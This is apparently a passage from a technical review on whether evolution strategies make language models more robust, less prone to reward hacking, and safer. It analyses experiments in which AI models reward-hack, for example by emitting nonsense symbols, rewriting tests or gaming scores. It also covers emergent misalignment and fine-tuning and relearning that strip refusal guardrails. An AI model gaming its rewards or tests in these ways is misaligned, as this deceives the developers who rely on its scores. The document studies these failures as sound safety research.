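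This is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because the inequality gives a maximum for Δ, not a minimum. It also shows that a reward can be flat in two ways. The reward might barely depend on the exact actions, in which case the policy also tolerates disturbed actions. Or the actions might barely depend on the weights, so that J is small. A policy of this second kind could tolerate a lot of weight noise and still fall over when pushed. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adapts the proof to language models, where it needs further assumptions, such as a reward that changes smoothly with the model's actions.

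Lee and Yoon changed one thing at a time on three simulated robots. They added noise to the actions, made the torso 20% heavier, or reduced friction with the ground to 0.88 of its normal value. In a fourth test, they added noise to the reward during training and then tested the policy under normal conditions. The table gives the percentage of its normal reward that each policy kept.

| Disturbance | Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
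|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action noise of 0.2 | PPO | 31 | 46 | 12 |
| | PPO with SAM | 76 | 61 | 40 |
| Heavier torso | PPO | 80 | 48 | 16 |
| | PPO with SAM | 95 | 100 | 102 |
| Less friction | PPO | 101 | 51 | 95 |
| | PPO with SAM | 100 | 78 | 101 |
| Noisy training reward | PPO | 77 | 93 | 46 |
| | PPO with SAM | 92 | 96 | 83 |

Unlike Sun and colleagues, Lee and Yoon measured flatness. Adding SAM cut the largest curvature from 15,193 to 276 on HalfCheetah, from 7,240 to 272 on Walker2d and from 131 to 81 on Hopper. Their other measure, the loss averaged over Gaussian noise in the weights, also fell on all three robots. This average is close to what ES optimises.

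But more flattening didn't always bring a greater gain in robustness. SAM flattened Hopper's reward far less than the other two, yet it helped Hopper keep all of its reward with a heavier torso. The policies trained with SAM also earned more reward in normal conditions, so some of their advantage may come from a better gait. Robust adversarial RL, which trains a policy against an opponent that disturbs the simulation, did about as well as SAM with a heavier torso and sometimes better at extreme levels of friction.

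In another task, a simulated agent had to reach a goal in a space with a narrow gap between two obstacles. Agents trained with PPO tended to take the shortest route, close to the obstacles, while those trained with PPO and SAM avoided the gap and kept a safer distance. ES similarly keeps away from weights where performance collapses, as with the walking robot that stops short of the speed at which it falls. But tolerance of weight changes doesn't guarantee that an agent will keep a safe distance from physical obstacles.

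The claim that ES policies tolerate noisy environments or changed physics is still mostly inferred from flatness. Nisioti and colleagues altered sensor readings and physics, but they kept training after each change, so they measured how well ES adapts to new conditions rather than how well an unchanged policy copes with them. SAM is also an imperfect stand-in for ES, because it optimises for the worst nearby weight change and ES optimises for the average one.

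### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is one that an attacker has changed slightly in order to make a network fail. Input changes and weight changes are related. The first layer of a network multiplies the input x by a matrix of weights W, so changing the input with a matrix A has exactly the same effect as changing the weights:

$$W(x+\rho Ax)=(W+\rho WA)\,x$$

*Rényi Sharpness* uses this equivalence in its own PAC-Bayes bound. *Reward Sharpness Aware Fine Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) cites a similar duality between SAM and adversarial robustness. In its experiments on image generators, flattening the reward with respect to both the images and the weights gave the best results, better than flattening it with respect to the weights alone.

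The equivalence is weaker for ES because its noise is random, unlike an attacker's change. Suppose a first-layer unit has 1,000 inputs, each equal to 1, and 1,000 weights, each equal to 0.1. Weight noise of σ = 0.02 typically shifts the unit's signal by 0.02 × √1,000, or about 0.63. Suppose ES has found a network that still works after a shift of that size.

Random noise of about 0.2 per input causes the same shift, so the network tolerates 20% noise in its inputs as well as in its weights. An attacker who changes every input in the direction that hurts most can shift the signal by 0.63 with a change of only 0.0063 per input. A network that tolerates 20% random noise therefore tolerates a deliberate change of only about 0.6%, and the gap grows with the number of inputs.

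Qiu and colleagues expect ES to protect language models against adversarial attacks, but they didn't test this. The link between tolerating weight noise and resisting attacks is weaker still for language models, because an attacker usually changes the words of a prompt instead of adding small numbers to the model's inputs. Changing the words can greatly change the signals inside the model.

### Rounding the weights

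Developers often store a network's weights with fewer bits so that the network takes less memory and runs faster. This rounds each weight to the nearest point on a grid. If the points are a distance h apart, the rounding errors are spread roughly evenly between −h/2 and h/2, with a standard deviation of h/√12. For most purposes these errors look like random noise, so they resemble the random weight changes that ES uses in training much more closely than adversarial inputs do.

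Suppose the weights in a block lie between −0.06 and 0.06.

| Bits per weight | Grid spacing h | Typical rounding error |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0005 | 0.00014 |
| 5 | 0.0039 | 0.0011 |
| 4 | 0.0080 | 0.0023 |

With these weights, the usual ES noise for language models, σ = 0.001, is about as large as the error from rounding to 5 bits. The offspring's average score, which training already produces, is therefore an estimate of the centre's score after rounding to 5 bits. Since the offspring score well below the centre late in training, rounding to 5 bits would probably reduce such a model's accuracy noticeably, while rounding to 8 bits might reduce it very little.

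That forecast doesn't show whether an ES model survives rounding better than an RL model. Lehman and colleagues suggested in 2018 that tolerant networks should need less numerical precision, but didn't test it. A test would take little compute. It would round an ES model and an equally accurate GRPO model to the same number of bits and compare their losses. It should use the rounding methods that developers use in practice, because many of these methods adjust the grid to protect the most sensitive weights, which could shrink any advantage that ES has.

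A developer who plans to use 4 bits might want to train with σ of at least 0.0023, and more if the argument for extra training noise in *Incorruptible Neural Networks* applies. However, σ may not be able to go much higher. Sun and colleagues trained several models successfully at σ = 0.002, but in Kaya and Hashemi's runs σ = 0.004 was too large for ES to train language models well.

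## Are evolution strategies less prone to reward hacking?

Evolution strategies (ES) may be less prone to reward hacking, but the direct evidence is one small experiment, which can't show why. Qiu and colleagues rewarded a language model only for giving short answers. Some GRPO runs ended in nonsense, but they report that no ES run did. They attribute this to ES optimising a distribution of models, arguing that a hacked solution rarely has good solutions around it. That is true only of exploits that need precise weights, and their task gives little reason to think its exploit did.

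### A reward for short answers

Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B on just two prompts. One was "Solve: 3 + 5 =", with the reference answer "8". The other asked whether penguins can fly if all birds can fly and penguins are birds, with the reference answer "No". The reward was minus the difference in length, in characters, between the model's answer and the reference, so it didn't depend on whether the answer was right. (The second reference answer is arguably wrong, since the premises imply that penguins can fly. The reward would dock "Yes" one point for its extra letter.)

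They trained the model four times with each setting, for 1,000 steps, using 30 offspring for ES and 30 sampled answers per prompt for GRPO. They then asked each trained model eight new questions, such as the capital of France, and sampled 20 answers to each. They measured the reward and the KL divergence from the original model, which they use to gauge how much of its earlier behaviour remains. GRPO can include a penalty on KL divergence, whose strength β the developer chooses, but ES had no such penalty.

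The table gives the mean and standard deviation across runs. A reward of 1 means that every answer had exactly the reference length, and 0 means that answers missed it by an average of 2,000 characters.

| Method | Reward | KL divergence | Hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, β = 0 | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | In some runs |
| GRPO, β = 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | In some runs |
| GRPO, β = 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | None seen |
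| GRPO, β = 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | None seen |
| ES, σ = 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | None seen |
| ES, σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | None seen |

With little or no KL penalty, GRPO sometimes learned to answer with a few meaningless symbols. A slightly stronger penalty stopped this. ES reached a similar reward without any penalty. At a reward of about 0.91, it changed the model's outputs half as much as GRPO did, and its results varied much less from run to run.

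### What the table leaves out

The averages for the first two rows leave out the runs that hacked, so the table doesn't show how often GRPO hacked. Leaving out these runs may be why GRPO without a penalty appears to have a lower KL divergence than GRPO with one. Qiu and colleagues also kept only settings with an average reward above 0.85, which left two of the three ES noise scales and four of the eleven GRPO penalties.

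The ES rows are based on eight runs. If ES produced reward hacking in one run out of five on average, all eight runs would still be free of it about 17% of the time.

Accounts of the result also differ. Qiu and colleagues write that ES showed no hacking, and Cognizant advertises "no observable reward hacking", but the abstract of Qiu and colleagues' conference version claims only "reduced susceptibility". *Replacing RL w/ Parameter-based Evolutionary Strategies*, a LessWrong post about the paper, mentions "a couple of examples" of ES giving short answers that miss the question, though far fewer than with RL. The post doesn't describe these examples, so we can't tell whether they were hacks by the paper's standard.

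ES also fell well short of the maximum reward. A model that answered all eight test questions with one random symbol would score about 0.999. The ES averages of 0.889 and 0.919 correspond to missing the reference length by 222 and 162 characters. Most ES answers scored close to 1, so a minority of long answers probably caused most of the gap. The experiment doesn't show what ES would do if training continued until the reward was nearly perfect.

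Less hacking and a low KL divergence are different things, though the LessWrong post treats them as the same. With β = 0.0167, GRPO moved further from the original model than in any other row and didn't hack. But the two are related. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes how optimising hard against an imperfect reward harms true quality once the KL divergence is large, and lists a stronger pull toward the original model as a standard remedy. ES may have hacked less simply because it changed the model's answers less.

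A low KL divergence on eight easy questions is also weak evidence that the model has kept its other abilities, which drift can damage in runs this long.

### Does a hack lack good neighbours?

The neighbour argument applies the earlier two-peak comparison to reward hacking, with the hack on the tall narrow peak and honest success on the broad one. If the argument holds, ES should avoid a hack that stops working when the weights change slightly.

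In the conciseness task, the hack and the honest answer earn the same reward. If the centre answers "8" and its offspring answer "8", "7" or "#", they all earn full reward. A centre that answers "#", with offspring that give other single symbols, earns exactly the same average. The smoothed objective is therefore the same for both centres, and surely more weight settings produce a one-character answer than produce a correct one. Evolution strategies could still favour the honest answer if models that produce nonsense are more likely to ramble when noise is added to their weights, because one very long answer lowers the average reward a lot. Nobody appears to have measured this.

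Most of the hacks that worry developers score higher than honest work. Suppose an exploit scores 1 and an honest solution scores 0.8, both on bell-shaped peaks with 50 curved directions, and the honest peak is 5σ wide. If the exploit's peak is just as wide, its average reward is higher at every noise scale. The exploit loses its advantage once its peak is narrower than about 4.5σ. If the exploit scores ten times as much as the honest solution, its peak has to be narrower than about 2.7σ for ES to favor the honest solution. With many curved directions, a 10% difference in width can determine which solution ES favors, and that difference can help either one.

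An exploit could easily tolerate more weight noise than a real solution. Suppose the noise leaves each word a model picks unchanged 99.9% of the time. A 20-word trick that passes the checker on every problem would survive intact 98% of the time, and a 500-word solution only 61% of the time. The real gap would be smaller, because many word changes wouldn't spoil a solution. Still, a short trick that works on every problem puts fewer constraints on the weights than solving each problem does, so ES would then favour the trick.

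ES can also improve a centre that has no good neighbours, as it did in Dailey and colleagues' runs. It could likewise improve a hacked centre, as long as the neighbours' scores differed enough for ES to estimate which direction raises the score.

### One lucky offspring

A reader of the LessWrong post raised another problem. If one of 1,000 offspring finds an exploit and scores 100 while the other 999 score 1, ES moves mostly toward the exploit.

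Qiu and colleagues' z-scoring doesn't prevent this. The mean score is 1.099 and the standard deviation is 3.13, so the exploit's z-score is 31.6 and each of the others' is about −0.03. The other 999 noise vectors partly cancel, so the exploit contributes about 32 times as much to the step as all of them together. Its z-score would be the same if it scored a million, because when one of N offspring scores higher than the rest and the rest tie, its z-score is always √(N − 1).

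With a learning rate of half of σ, one step moves the centre only 1.6% of the way to the offspring that found the exploit. The effect of later steps depends on the exploit's shape. Suppose an offspring initially needs noise above 3.09 standard deviations in one particular direction to find it, which happens once in 1,000 draws. Each step in that direction makes the next discovery more likely, and after about 20 steps half of the offspring find it.

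In the opposite case, an exploit needs the right noise in thousands of directions at once. Random noise would almost never find such an exploit, and moving 1.6% closer to it would hardly help, so ES is well protected against exploits that need very precise weights. But an exploit that one random offspring in 1,000 can find must depend on few directions or cover a broad region, and ES can climb toward it.

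With 30 offspring, the same exploit appears in only about 3% of steps. When it does, its z-score is 5.4, and the centre moves about 9% of the way toward it. If the exploit depends on one direction, as above, it would take about 65 steps on average for half of the offspring to use it. The conciseness runs lasted 1,000 steps, so a small population would have delayed a hack like this without preventing it.

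The ranks that Salimans and colleagues used give more protection than z-scores. If only one of 1,000 offspring finds the exploit and the other 999 scores differ even slightly, its rank is worth a z-score of only 1.7, hardly more than the runner-up's. The push toward the exploit is then 18 times weaker than with z-scores. As more offspring find the exploit, ranks reward them almost as strongly as z-scores do. The claim that ES hacks less is based on the z-score version, which a rare exploit sways more easily.

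### Fewer chances to stumble on an exploit

Qiu and colleagues offer a second explanation, which doesn't involve neighbours. GRPO samples every word of an answer at random, and each draw is another chance to find something that exploits the reward. ES offspring always pick their most probable next word, so they don't get those chances.

Suppose one in 1,000 of the original model's answers is just a nonsense symbol. GRPO samples 60,000 answers over the run, so about 60 would use this trick even if its probability never rose. Each would score close to the best possible, and GRPO would make the trick more likely.

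An ES offspring produces the symbol only if the noise in its weights makes the symbol the model's first choice. If the right answer has a probability of 90% and the symbol 0.1%, the symbol's score has to rise by about 6.8 (the natural logarithm of 900) relative to the right answer's, which small weight noise would rarely achieve. ES could therefore miss an exploit that would have tolerated weight noise once learned.

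This explanation seems to fit the conciseness result better than the neighbour argument does, because it holds even though nonsense and correct answers earn the same reward. We could test it by training ES with offspring that sample their words at random. If nonsense then appears, it was the deterministic answers that had prevented it, rather than the averaging over weights.

If this explanation is right, evolution strategies wouldn't protect against hacks that the model already tends toward. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports hacking caused by too little exploration in gridworlds, small simulated environments in which a simple reward leaves out something that matters for safety. The models were competent enough at the start to find a rewarding strategy quickly, and they settled on it before they discovered the safe one. Larger models, different prompts and changes to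 the entropy bonus, which controls how random the policy is, did not fix this. Because the safe behaviour is the rare one here, a method that finds fewer behaviours by chance might miss it more often.

### Is hacking a recognisable kind of solution?

Another objection in the LessWrong discussion is that hacking isn't a natural category for the model or the reward, because whether a behaviour is a hack depends on what the developer wanted. A one-character answer to "3 + 5" is excellent if the character is "8" and a hack if it is "#". The commenter therefore doubted that anything as simple as sensitivity to weight noise could separate hacks from honest solutions. Another argument in the discussion is that ES only estimates the gradient of the expected reward, so it shouldn't behave very differently from RL. That argument fails when the noise is wide enough for the smoothed objective to differ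 from the reward, as a commenter later conceded, but the objection about categories still stands.

Some evidence from RL counts against the idea that evolution strategies are less prone to reward hacking. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tracked the main directions in which training changed the weights. These directions shifted much more in runs that hacked than in clean runs. When updates were restricted to directions taken from clean training, the model began to exploit the shortcut later and kept more of its mathematical reasoning ability. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) uses a model's internal signals to score how much each answer resembles a shortcut, and reduces the reward for answers that score high.

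So hacking can leave a detectable trace, at least within one kind of task. But Deng and colleagues found that trace in the path training takes, and a path can change direction on its way to a broad region as well as a narrow one. Their method would also be hard to use on ES, because nearly all of an ES update is random movement.

A third claim from the discussion is that evolutionary methods hack about as much as RL. Systems that evolve programs provide good evidence for this. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, has language models rewrite code and builds on the versions that score well. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematicians and others who use it, reports that reward hacking is a frequent failure. One user told the researchers that AlphaEvolve created a new type of list and changed what its length meant. Hacks remained common even after a separate AI agent checked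 the experiment's set-up for known loopholes.

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) explains how a single program with an inflated score can dominate the choice of parents and pass its hack on to the whole population. The paper's remedy is a second agent that reads each program's code and bars suspected hacks from becoming parents.

These systems are more like the genetic algorithm from the humanoid experiment than like ES, because they select each program on its own score instead of averaging over its neighbours' scores. They show that evolution alone doesn't protect against reward hacking, but they leave open whether averaging does.

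### Testing where hacking pays

There appears to be no published test of ES in an environment built to invite reward hacking. Such environments exist, and RL has already produced hacking in some of them. In the coding tasks of *From Rebound to Remedy*, a model can rewrite the tests meant to check its program. Models learn to do this during RL without prompting, and an observer can tell unambiguously which answers did it.

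*Countdown-Code* (2026) is a testbed for studying how hacking emerges and spreads to other tasks. Its experiments used GRPO and supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers. Qiu and colleagues have already used ES to train four of the same models, from the Qwen2.5 and Llama families, on the Countdown puzzle, so a direct comparison would need little new work. *Countdown-Code* also measures whether hacking carries over to two other sets of programming problems, HumanEval and LeetCode, where the hacking rate fell as the penalty for hacking rose.

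Comparing ES with RL on reward hacking requires an RL baseline that hacks. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an environment with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, in which RL produced less hacking than the researchers expected. They suspect this was because they used Qwen 3 models, which tend not to generalize hacking from one problem to another. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models generalized it much more readily after supervised fine-tuning. If ES produced no hacking in a similar environment, the choice of model might be the only reason.

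Testing in one environment wouldn't be enough, either. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares three ways of optimising a language model: changing its weights, selecting among its outputs, and revising its prompts. In a worked example with a small set of possible outputs, moving the scoring error from one output to another changes which behaviour each method favours. The same probably applies to ES and GRPO, which both change the weights but explore differently. ES might do well where the exploit is a rare symbol and badly where it is a short trick the model already finds easy.

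A reader in the LessWrong discussion suggested measuring the reward around solutions that hack. GRPO has already produced such models in the conciseness runs, so this could test the neighbour argument without training anything new. The test would add noise at σ = 0.001 to the weights of a hacked model and of a model that earns the same reward without hacking, then compare how much reward each keeps.

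## Would goals learned by evolution strategies be more stable?

There is little reason to expect goals learned by evolution strategies (ES) to be more stable. A goal here means the outcome that a system's behaviour steers toward across different situations, which may not be the one its designer intended. ES selects for networks that keep their training reward when their weights change, but a network's goal can change while its reward stays the same.

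A goal can be stable under weight noise, under further training or in new situations. Weight noise shifts every weight slightly and at random. Further training moves the weights in directions that depend on the new reward or dataset. A new situation changes the inputs but not the weights. ES directly trains only for stability under weight noise, and it stabilises the reward, not necessarily the goal.

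### Two goals that earn the same reward

Sometimes a policy learns to pursue a proxy, something that coincides with the intended goal during training. In a new situation where the two differ, it still acts competently but pursues the proxy, and its reward is low. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. Unlike reward hacking, it can happen even when the reward is exactly right, because the training situations never separate the proxy from the intended goal.

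The best-known example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). In CoinRun, a platform game, an agent starts on the left of each level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it, the agent ran skilfully to the end and missed the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports the same result from a replication.

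A plateau is a region of weights where every network earns the same training reward. Some networks on a plateau might go after the coin, while others run to the end of the level. If the offspring of both kinds do equally well, the smoothed objective F_σ is the same for both, and ES has no slope to follow toward either.

A policy with two weights makes this concrete. Let c be how strongly the agent moves toward the coin and r how strongly it moves right. In training the coin is always on the right, so only the sum matters. Suppose the reward is −(c + r − 1)². The smoothed objective is then

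$$F_\sigma(c,r)=-(c+r-1)^2-2\sigma^2$$

Every point on the line c + r = 1 has the same value, whatever the noise scale. But when the coin is on the left, the agent reaches it only if c is larger than r. For example, the agent gets the coin when (c, r) is (0.6, 0.4) but moves away from it when (c, r) is (0.4, 0.6).

Gradient descent would leave the centre at (0.6, 0.4), because the slope there is zero. ES would move it randomly along the line, because its steps include random movement in every direction. With z-scored rewards, 30 offspring, σ = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.05, the difference c − r typically changes by 0.013 in one step and by 0.41 over 1,000 steps. It starts at 0.2, so it would be negative after 1,000 steps in about 31% of runs, and the training reward would not show this. The random movement is just as likely to turn a proxy into the intended goal, but later steps could undo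 that change.

This argument needs adjusting for a language model, because ES spreads its drift over billions of directions. With Qiu and colleagues' settings, the weights move randomly by about 0.00009 per step along any single direction. If a network with a proxy goal lay one unit away, about as far as GRPO moved the weights on its first task, random movement would take roughly 120 million steps to cover that distance in the right direction. Drift is therefore unlikely to carry a language model from one well-defined goal to another particular one. It is more likely to wear away behaviour that depends a little on each of very many weights, as it can with skills that the reward doesn't measure.

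No published experiment appears to have tested ES for goal misgeneralisation. The known remedy is more varied training. In the original CoinRun experiments, the agent missed the coin less often when more of the training levels had randomly placed coins. In the replication, agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could then find coins placed anywhere. This should help ES too, because pursuing the two goals then earns different rewards. Weight noise doesn't create that difference, because it leaves the coin in the same place.

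### Which goals tolerate noise?

The plateau is level only if noise in the weights hurts networks that go after the coin and networks that run to the end equally, and often it won't. An agent that goes after the coin has to find it on the screen, while one that runs to the end has to do little more than move right. In the CoinRun experiments, running to the end seemed to be easier to learn.

Suppose that coin-seeking depends on 60 directions in the weights and running right on 50, and that the reward falls away in each direction as a bell curve 5σ wide. Both unperturbed policies score 1, but the coin-seeker's offspring average 0.31 and the runner's average 0.375, so the smoothed objective favours running right, the proxy goal. A proxy could also be more fragile than the intended goal, for instance if it depended on a faint detail of the training levels. Whether the bias favours the intended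 goal therefore depends on which goals occupy wide regions.

The most relevant evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a language model on harmful examples from one narrow area makes it harmful in many others. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions unrelated to medicine.

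They then tried to produce a model that gave bad advice only on medicine. Mixing in good advice on other subjects didn't work, but penalizing KL divergence from the original model's answers on those subjects did. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions.

This gave them a narrow and a general solution to the same task, which they compared in three forms: a single vector added to the model's internal signals, a small LoRA adapter, and a larger one. The general solution reached a lower loss on the medical training data with smaller weights. To test tolerance, they replaced part of each solution with random noise perpendicular to it, keeping its length the same. The narrow solution's loss rose faster in all three forms. When they removed the KL penalty from a narrow model and kept training it on bad medical advice,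 it drifted back to general misalignment.

If this carries over to ES, a bias toward tolerant weights would favour the general solution, and more strongly than the loss alone does. The inference has some gaps:

- Turner, Soligo and colleagues used gradient training throughout.
- They scaled the noise to the size of each solution. ES noise has a fixed size per weight, and the narrow solutions usually needed larger weights, so fixed noise would disturb them relatively less.
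- They disturbed only the added vector or adapter, whereas ES usually disturbs the whole model.

The discussion under the post contains a possible explanation. A narrowly misaligned model needs something like a check for whether the question is medical. If the check wrongly fails on a training example, the model gives good advice where the data has bad advice, and the training loss heavily penalizes a confident mismatch. A generally misaligned model doesn't need this check. Another reader doubted that a language model would often fail to recognise a medical question. Weight noise would presumably make the check fail more often, which would strengthen the bias toward general misalignment. But most rewards for ES are bounded, which would limit the penalty for a failed check, so the gap between the two solutions might be smaller.

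ES also gives a model much less information about what to learn than training on example answers does, but this doesn't protect against emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning causes it too, when a grader rewards incorrect answers. Since the model receives only a score, general misalignment must be "easy to specify". ES receives only one score for each offspring's whole set of answers. The starting point matters as well, since models without safety training became much more misaligned in the same experiments than models with it.

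The bias is not harmful in itself. If a developer rewards good medical advice, the general solution of giving good advice everywhere may also be the one that better tolerates weight changes. Turner, Soligo and colleagues compared two ways of behaving badly and found that the broader one was more robust. Safety training often aims to produce a conditional policy, such as refusing harmful requests while helping with similar harmless ones. If weight noise breaks conditions first, it would blur such distinctions whether or not they are desirable.

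### Do guardrails survive ES training?

Guardrails are a model's trained habits of refusing harmful requests. Qiu and colleagues claim that fine-tuning with ES is less likely to remove a model's existing guardrails, because ES is less prone to reward hacking. They also claim that later fine-tuning is less likely to compromise the guardrails, because ES solutions tolerate weight changes. They did not test either claim.

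The argument from reward hacking is limited, because models can lose guardrails without reward hacking. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, an ordinary set of instructions and answers. The training involved no reward to hack, but the model's rate of harmful responses rose from 5.5% to 31.8%.

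For the claim about later fine-tuning, Qiu and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Chen and colleagues that seems to be an earlier version of this one. Chen and colleagues added increasing amounts of random noise to the weights of three models, each with 7 to 8 billion weights, and scored them on general knowledge, maths, programming and refusing harmful requests. Scores stayed almost constant up to a certain distance from the original weights, a region they call a basin, and then collapsed. The basin for refusals was as wide as the one for general knowledge in the Llama and Qwen models, but much narrower in the Mistral model. For Qwen2.5-7B, they estimate with 99% confidence that refusals survive noise of σ = 0.01 in more than 90% of random directions.

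These widths are some evidence that guardrails survive ES training. By the random-walk formula, each weight drifts by about 0.002 over 500 steps with the Countdown settings, and would take 12,000 steps to drift by 0.01. The random part of an ordinary run should therefore leave Qwen2.5-7B's refusals intact. The prediction is less certain for other models. The basin for general knowledge was equally wide in Qwen2.5-7B, yet MMLU scores fell in the four-task experiment on Qwen3-4B, where the drift was only 0.0027 per weight.

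This margin comes from the training that the model had before ES. ES on Countdown doesn't score refusals, so losing them doesn't lower an offspring's reward. The skills that ES teaches may have much narrower basins. After ES training on Sudoku, for example, noise of 0.001 made Dailey and colleagues' Qwen model do far worse. Refusals in the same model family, which its developers had trained with gradients, withstood ten times as much noise. Refusing is probably an easier skill than Sudoku, so this comparison is weak evidence about which method finds wider regions. But it is a reason not to assume that whatever ES teaches will be hard to dislodge.

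### Does a wider basin resist later fine-tuning?

Some evidence suggests that a larger safety basin makes a model's alignment harder to undo. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) summarises work by Peng and colleagues, who measured basin size with a score called VISAGE. Models with higher scores needed more harmful training data before their alignment broke. This is a correlation, and the models also differed in other ways.

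Chen and colleagues deliberately widened the basin. They trained a GPT-2 model with 127 million weights on web text, adding noise of σ = 0.01 to its weights at every step. They then fine-tuned it on Alpaca with an ordinary optimiser and measured how much of its earlier ability it lost. The noise-trained model lost less than models trained normally, with SAM, or with a form of dropout, which randomly disturbs a network's internal signals. The models that lost less ability under random noise also lost less under fine-tuning.

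This is the closest thing to a test of Qiu and colleagues' claim, because the noisy training, like ES, optimised an average over randomly perturbed copies of the weights. But Chen and colleagues used backpropagation, and they applied the noise throughout pretraining on text of every kind, so the average covered the abilities they later tested. ES fine-tuning averages only the reward for one task. The model also had no guardrails to lose, since it had learned only to predict web text.

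Chen and colleagues also prove a guarantee for any fine-tuning, whatever the data. Let S be a benchmark score between 0 and 1, averaged over weight noise of scale σ, and let L be the distance that fine-tuning moves the weights. Then

$$S_{\text{after}}\;\ge\;\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(S_{\text{before}})-\frac{L}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability under the bell curve. The reasoning is that the clouds before and after fine-tuning overlap. If they overlap a lot, they contain mostly the same networks, so their average scores can't differ much.

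They describe the guarantee as loose, and it is too weak to be useful for real fine-tuning. With their values for Qwen2.5-7B's refusals, σ = 0.003 and a score of 0.9, the guaranteed score falls to 0.5 once the weights have moved 0.0038 units. GRPO moved them about 1 unit on its first task, and ES moved them 87. To keep the guarantee above 0.5 after GRPO's move, the basin would have to be about 260 times as wide.

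The guarantee is so weak because it has to cover the worst direction. When Chen and colleagues searched for the direction that did the most damage, every ability collapsed after a very small step. Ordinary fine-tuning falls between random noise and this worst case. They tracked how the abilities of Qwen2.5-7B changed along the paths taken by three kinds of fine-tuning. Along the path to the developers' own long-context version, the model behaved much as it did under random noise. Along the path from Alpaca training, abilities held up over a shorter distance and then dropped more sharply. Along the path from ten training steps on harmful examples, safety collapsed quickly while the other abilities held up.

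*AsFT* (2025) finds a similar asymmetry. A model stayed safe over a far wider range when its weights were moved along the direction of safety training than along the direction of harmful fine-tuning. ES noise has only a small component along any single steep direction, so a model that tolerates this noise can still be easy to break on purpose, just as a model that tolerates random noise in its inputs can still fail on adversarial ones.

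*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that even if fine-tuning on a benign task starts out perpendicular to the steep directions that matter for safety, the curvature of the task's loss then bends the path toward them. The predicted damage to alignment grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the training time would multiply the damage by 16. We would expect this if the weights accelerate toward the sensitive region, because the distance they move then grows with the square of time and the damage grows with the square of that distance.

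Damage from the random drift of ES should at first grow only in proportion to time, so a run twice as long would do twice the damage. But ES also follows the slope of the reward on average, so the same bending could affect ES too. Nobody appears to have measured which effect is larger in practice.

### Making a particular behaviour last

Research on unlearning shows more directly how flatness can make a change to a model last. Unlearning means training a model to lose certain knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon, while keeping the rest. It is often easy to reverse. In *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025) took a 7-billion-weight model that had unlearned hazardous biology and fine-tuned it for one pass over 20 to 60 examples of the forgotten material, after which it gave harmful answers again.

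To prevent this, they treat relearning as an attack on the weights. Their training minimises two losses. The forget loss is low when the model fails to produce the hazardous material, and the retain loss is low when it keeps its other abilities. They apply SAM to the forget loss alone, so that this loss stays low even after the small weight change that would raise it most. They report that SAM consistently improved resistance to relearning and also helped against prompts designed to extract the forgotten knowledge.

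Other ways of smoothing the loss helped too. Randomised smoothing, one of the methods that Fan and colleagues build on, averages a loss over Gaussian noise, as ES does with a reward. But their training used gradients, and so did later work. *Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (2026), for example, uses SAM to make models that handle both images and text unlearn their hallucinations permanently.

*Antibody* (2026) protects guardrails by moving the model, during safety training, to a region where the loss on harmful examples is flat. An attacker who later fine-tunes the model on harmful examples then has little gradient to follow. ES instead flattens the reward the developer is training on. A Countdown reward includes neither the forget loss nor the harmful examples, so averaging it over a cloud of perturbed weights does not specifically flatten the forget loss or the loss on harmful examples.

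A developer could include safety in the ES reward instead. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, did this with VibeThinker-3B, a small model that had become less safe than its parent model during reasoning training. The reward favoured refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones helpfully, and the ES training used only 30 prompts. They ran plain ES and a version with an anchor, which pulls the weights back toward their starting values by a fixed fraction of the distance at every step.

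The table gives the percentage of responses to 200 new harmful prompts that a judge rated unsafe, and accuracy on 200 maths problems.

| Model | Unsafe responses | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 15.4 | 93.0 |
| After plain ES | 13.8 | 91.5 |
| After anchored ES | 9.9 | 92.5 |
| After GRPO | 15.2 | 88.0 |

The parent model, Qwen2.5-3B, gave 10.5% unsafe responses. The improvement from plain ES could be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from a 3.9-point drop to a 0.4-point rise. Anchored ES beat plain ES by 3.8 points, with an interval from 1.6 to 6.1. GRPO isn't a fair comparison because it used 1,000 prompts and a different amount of computation.

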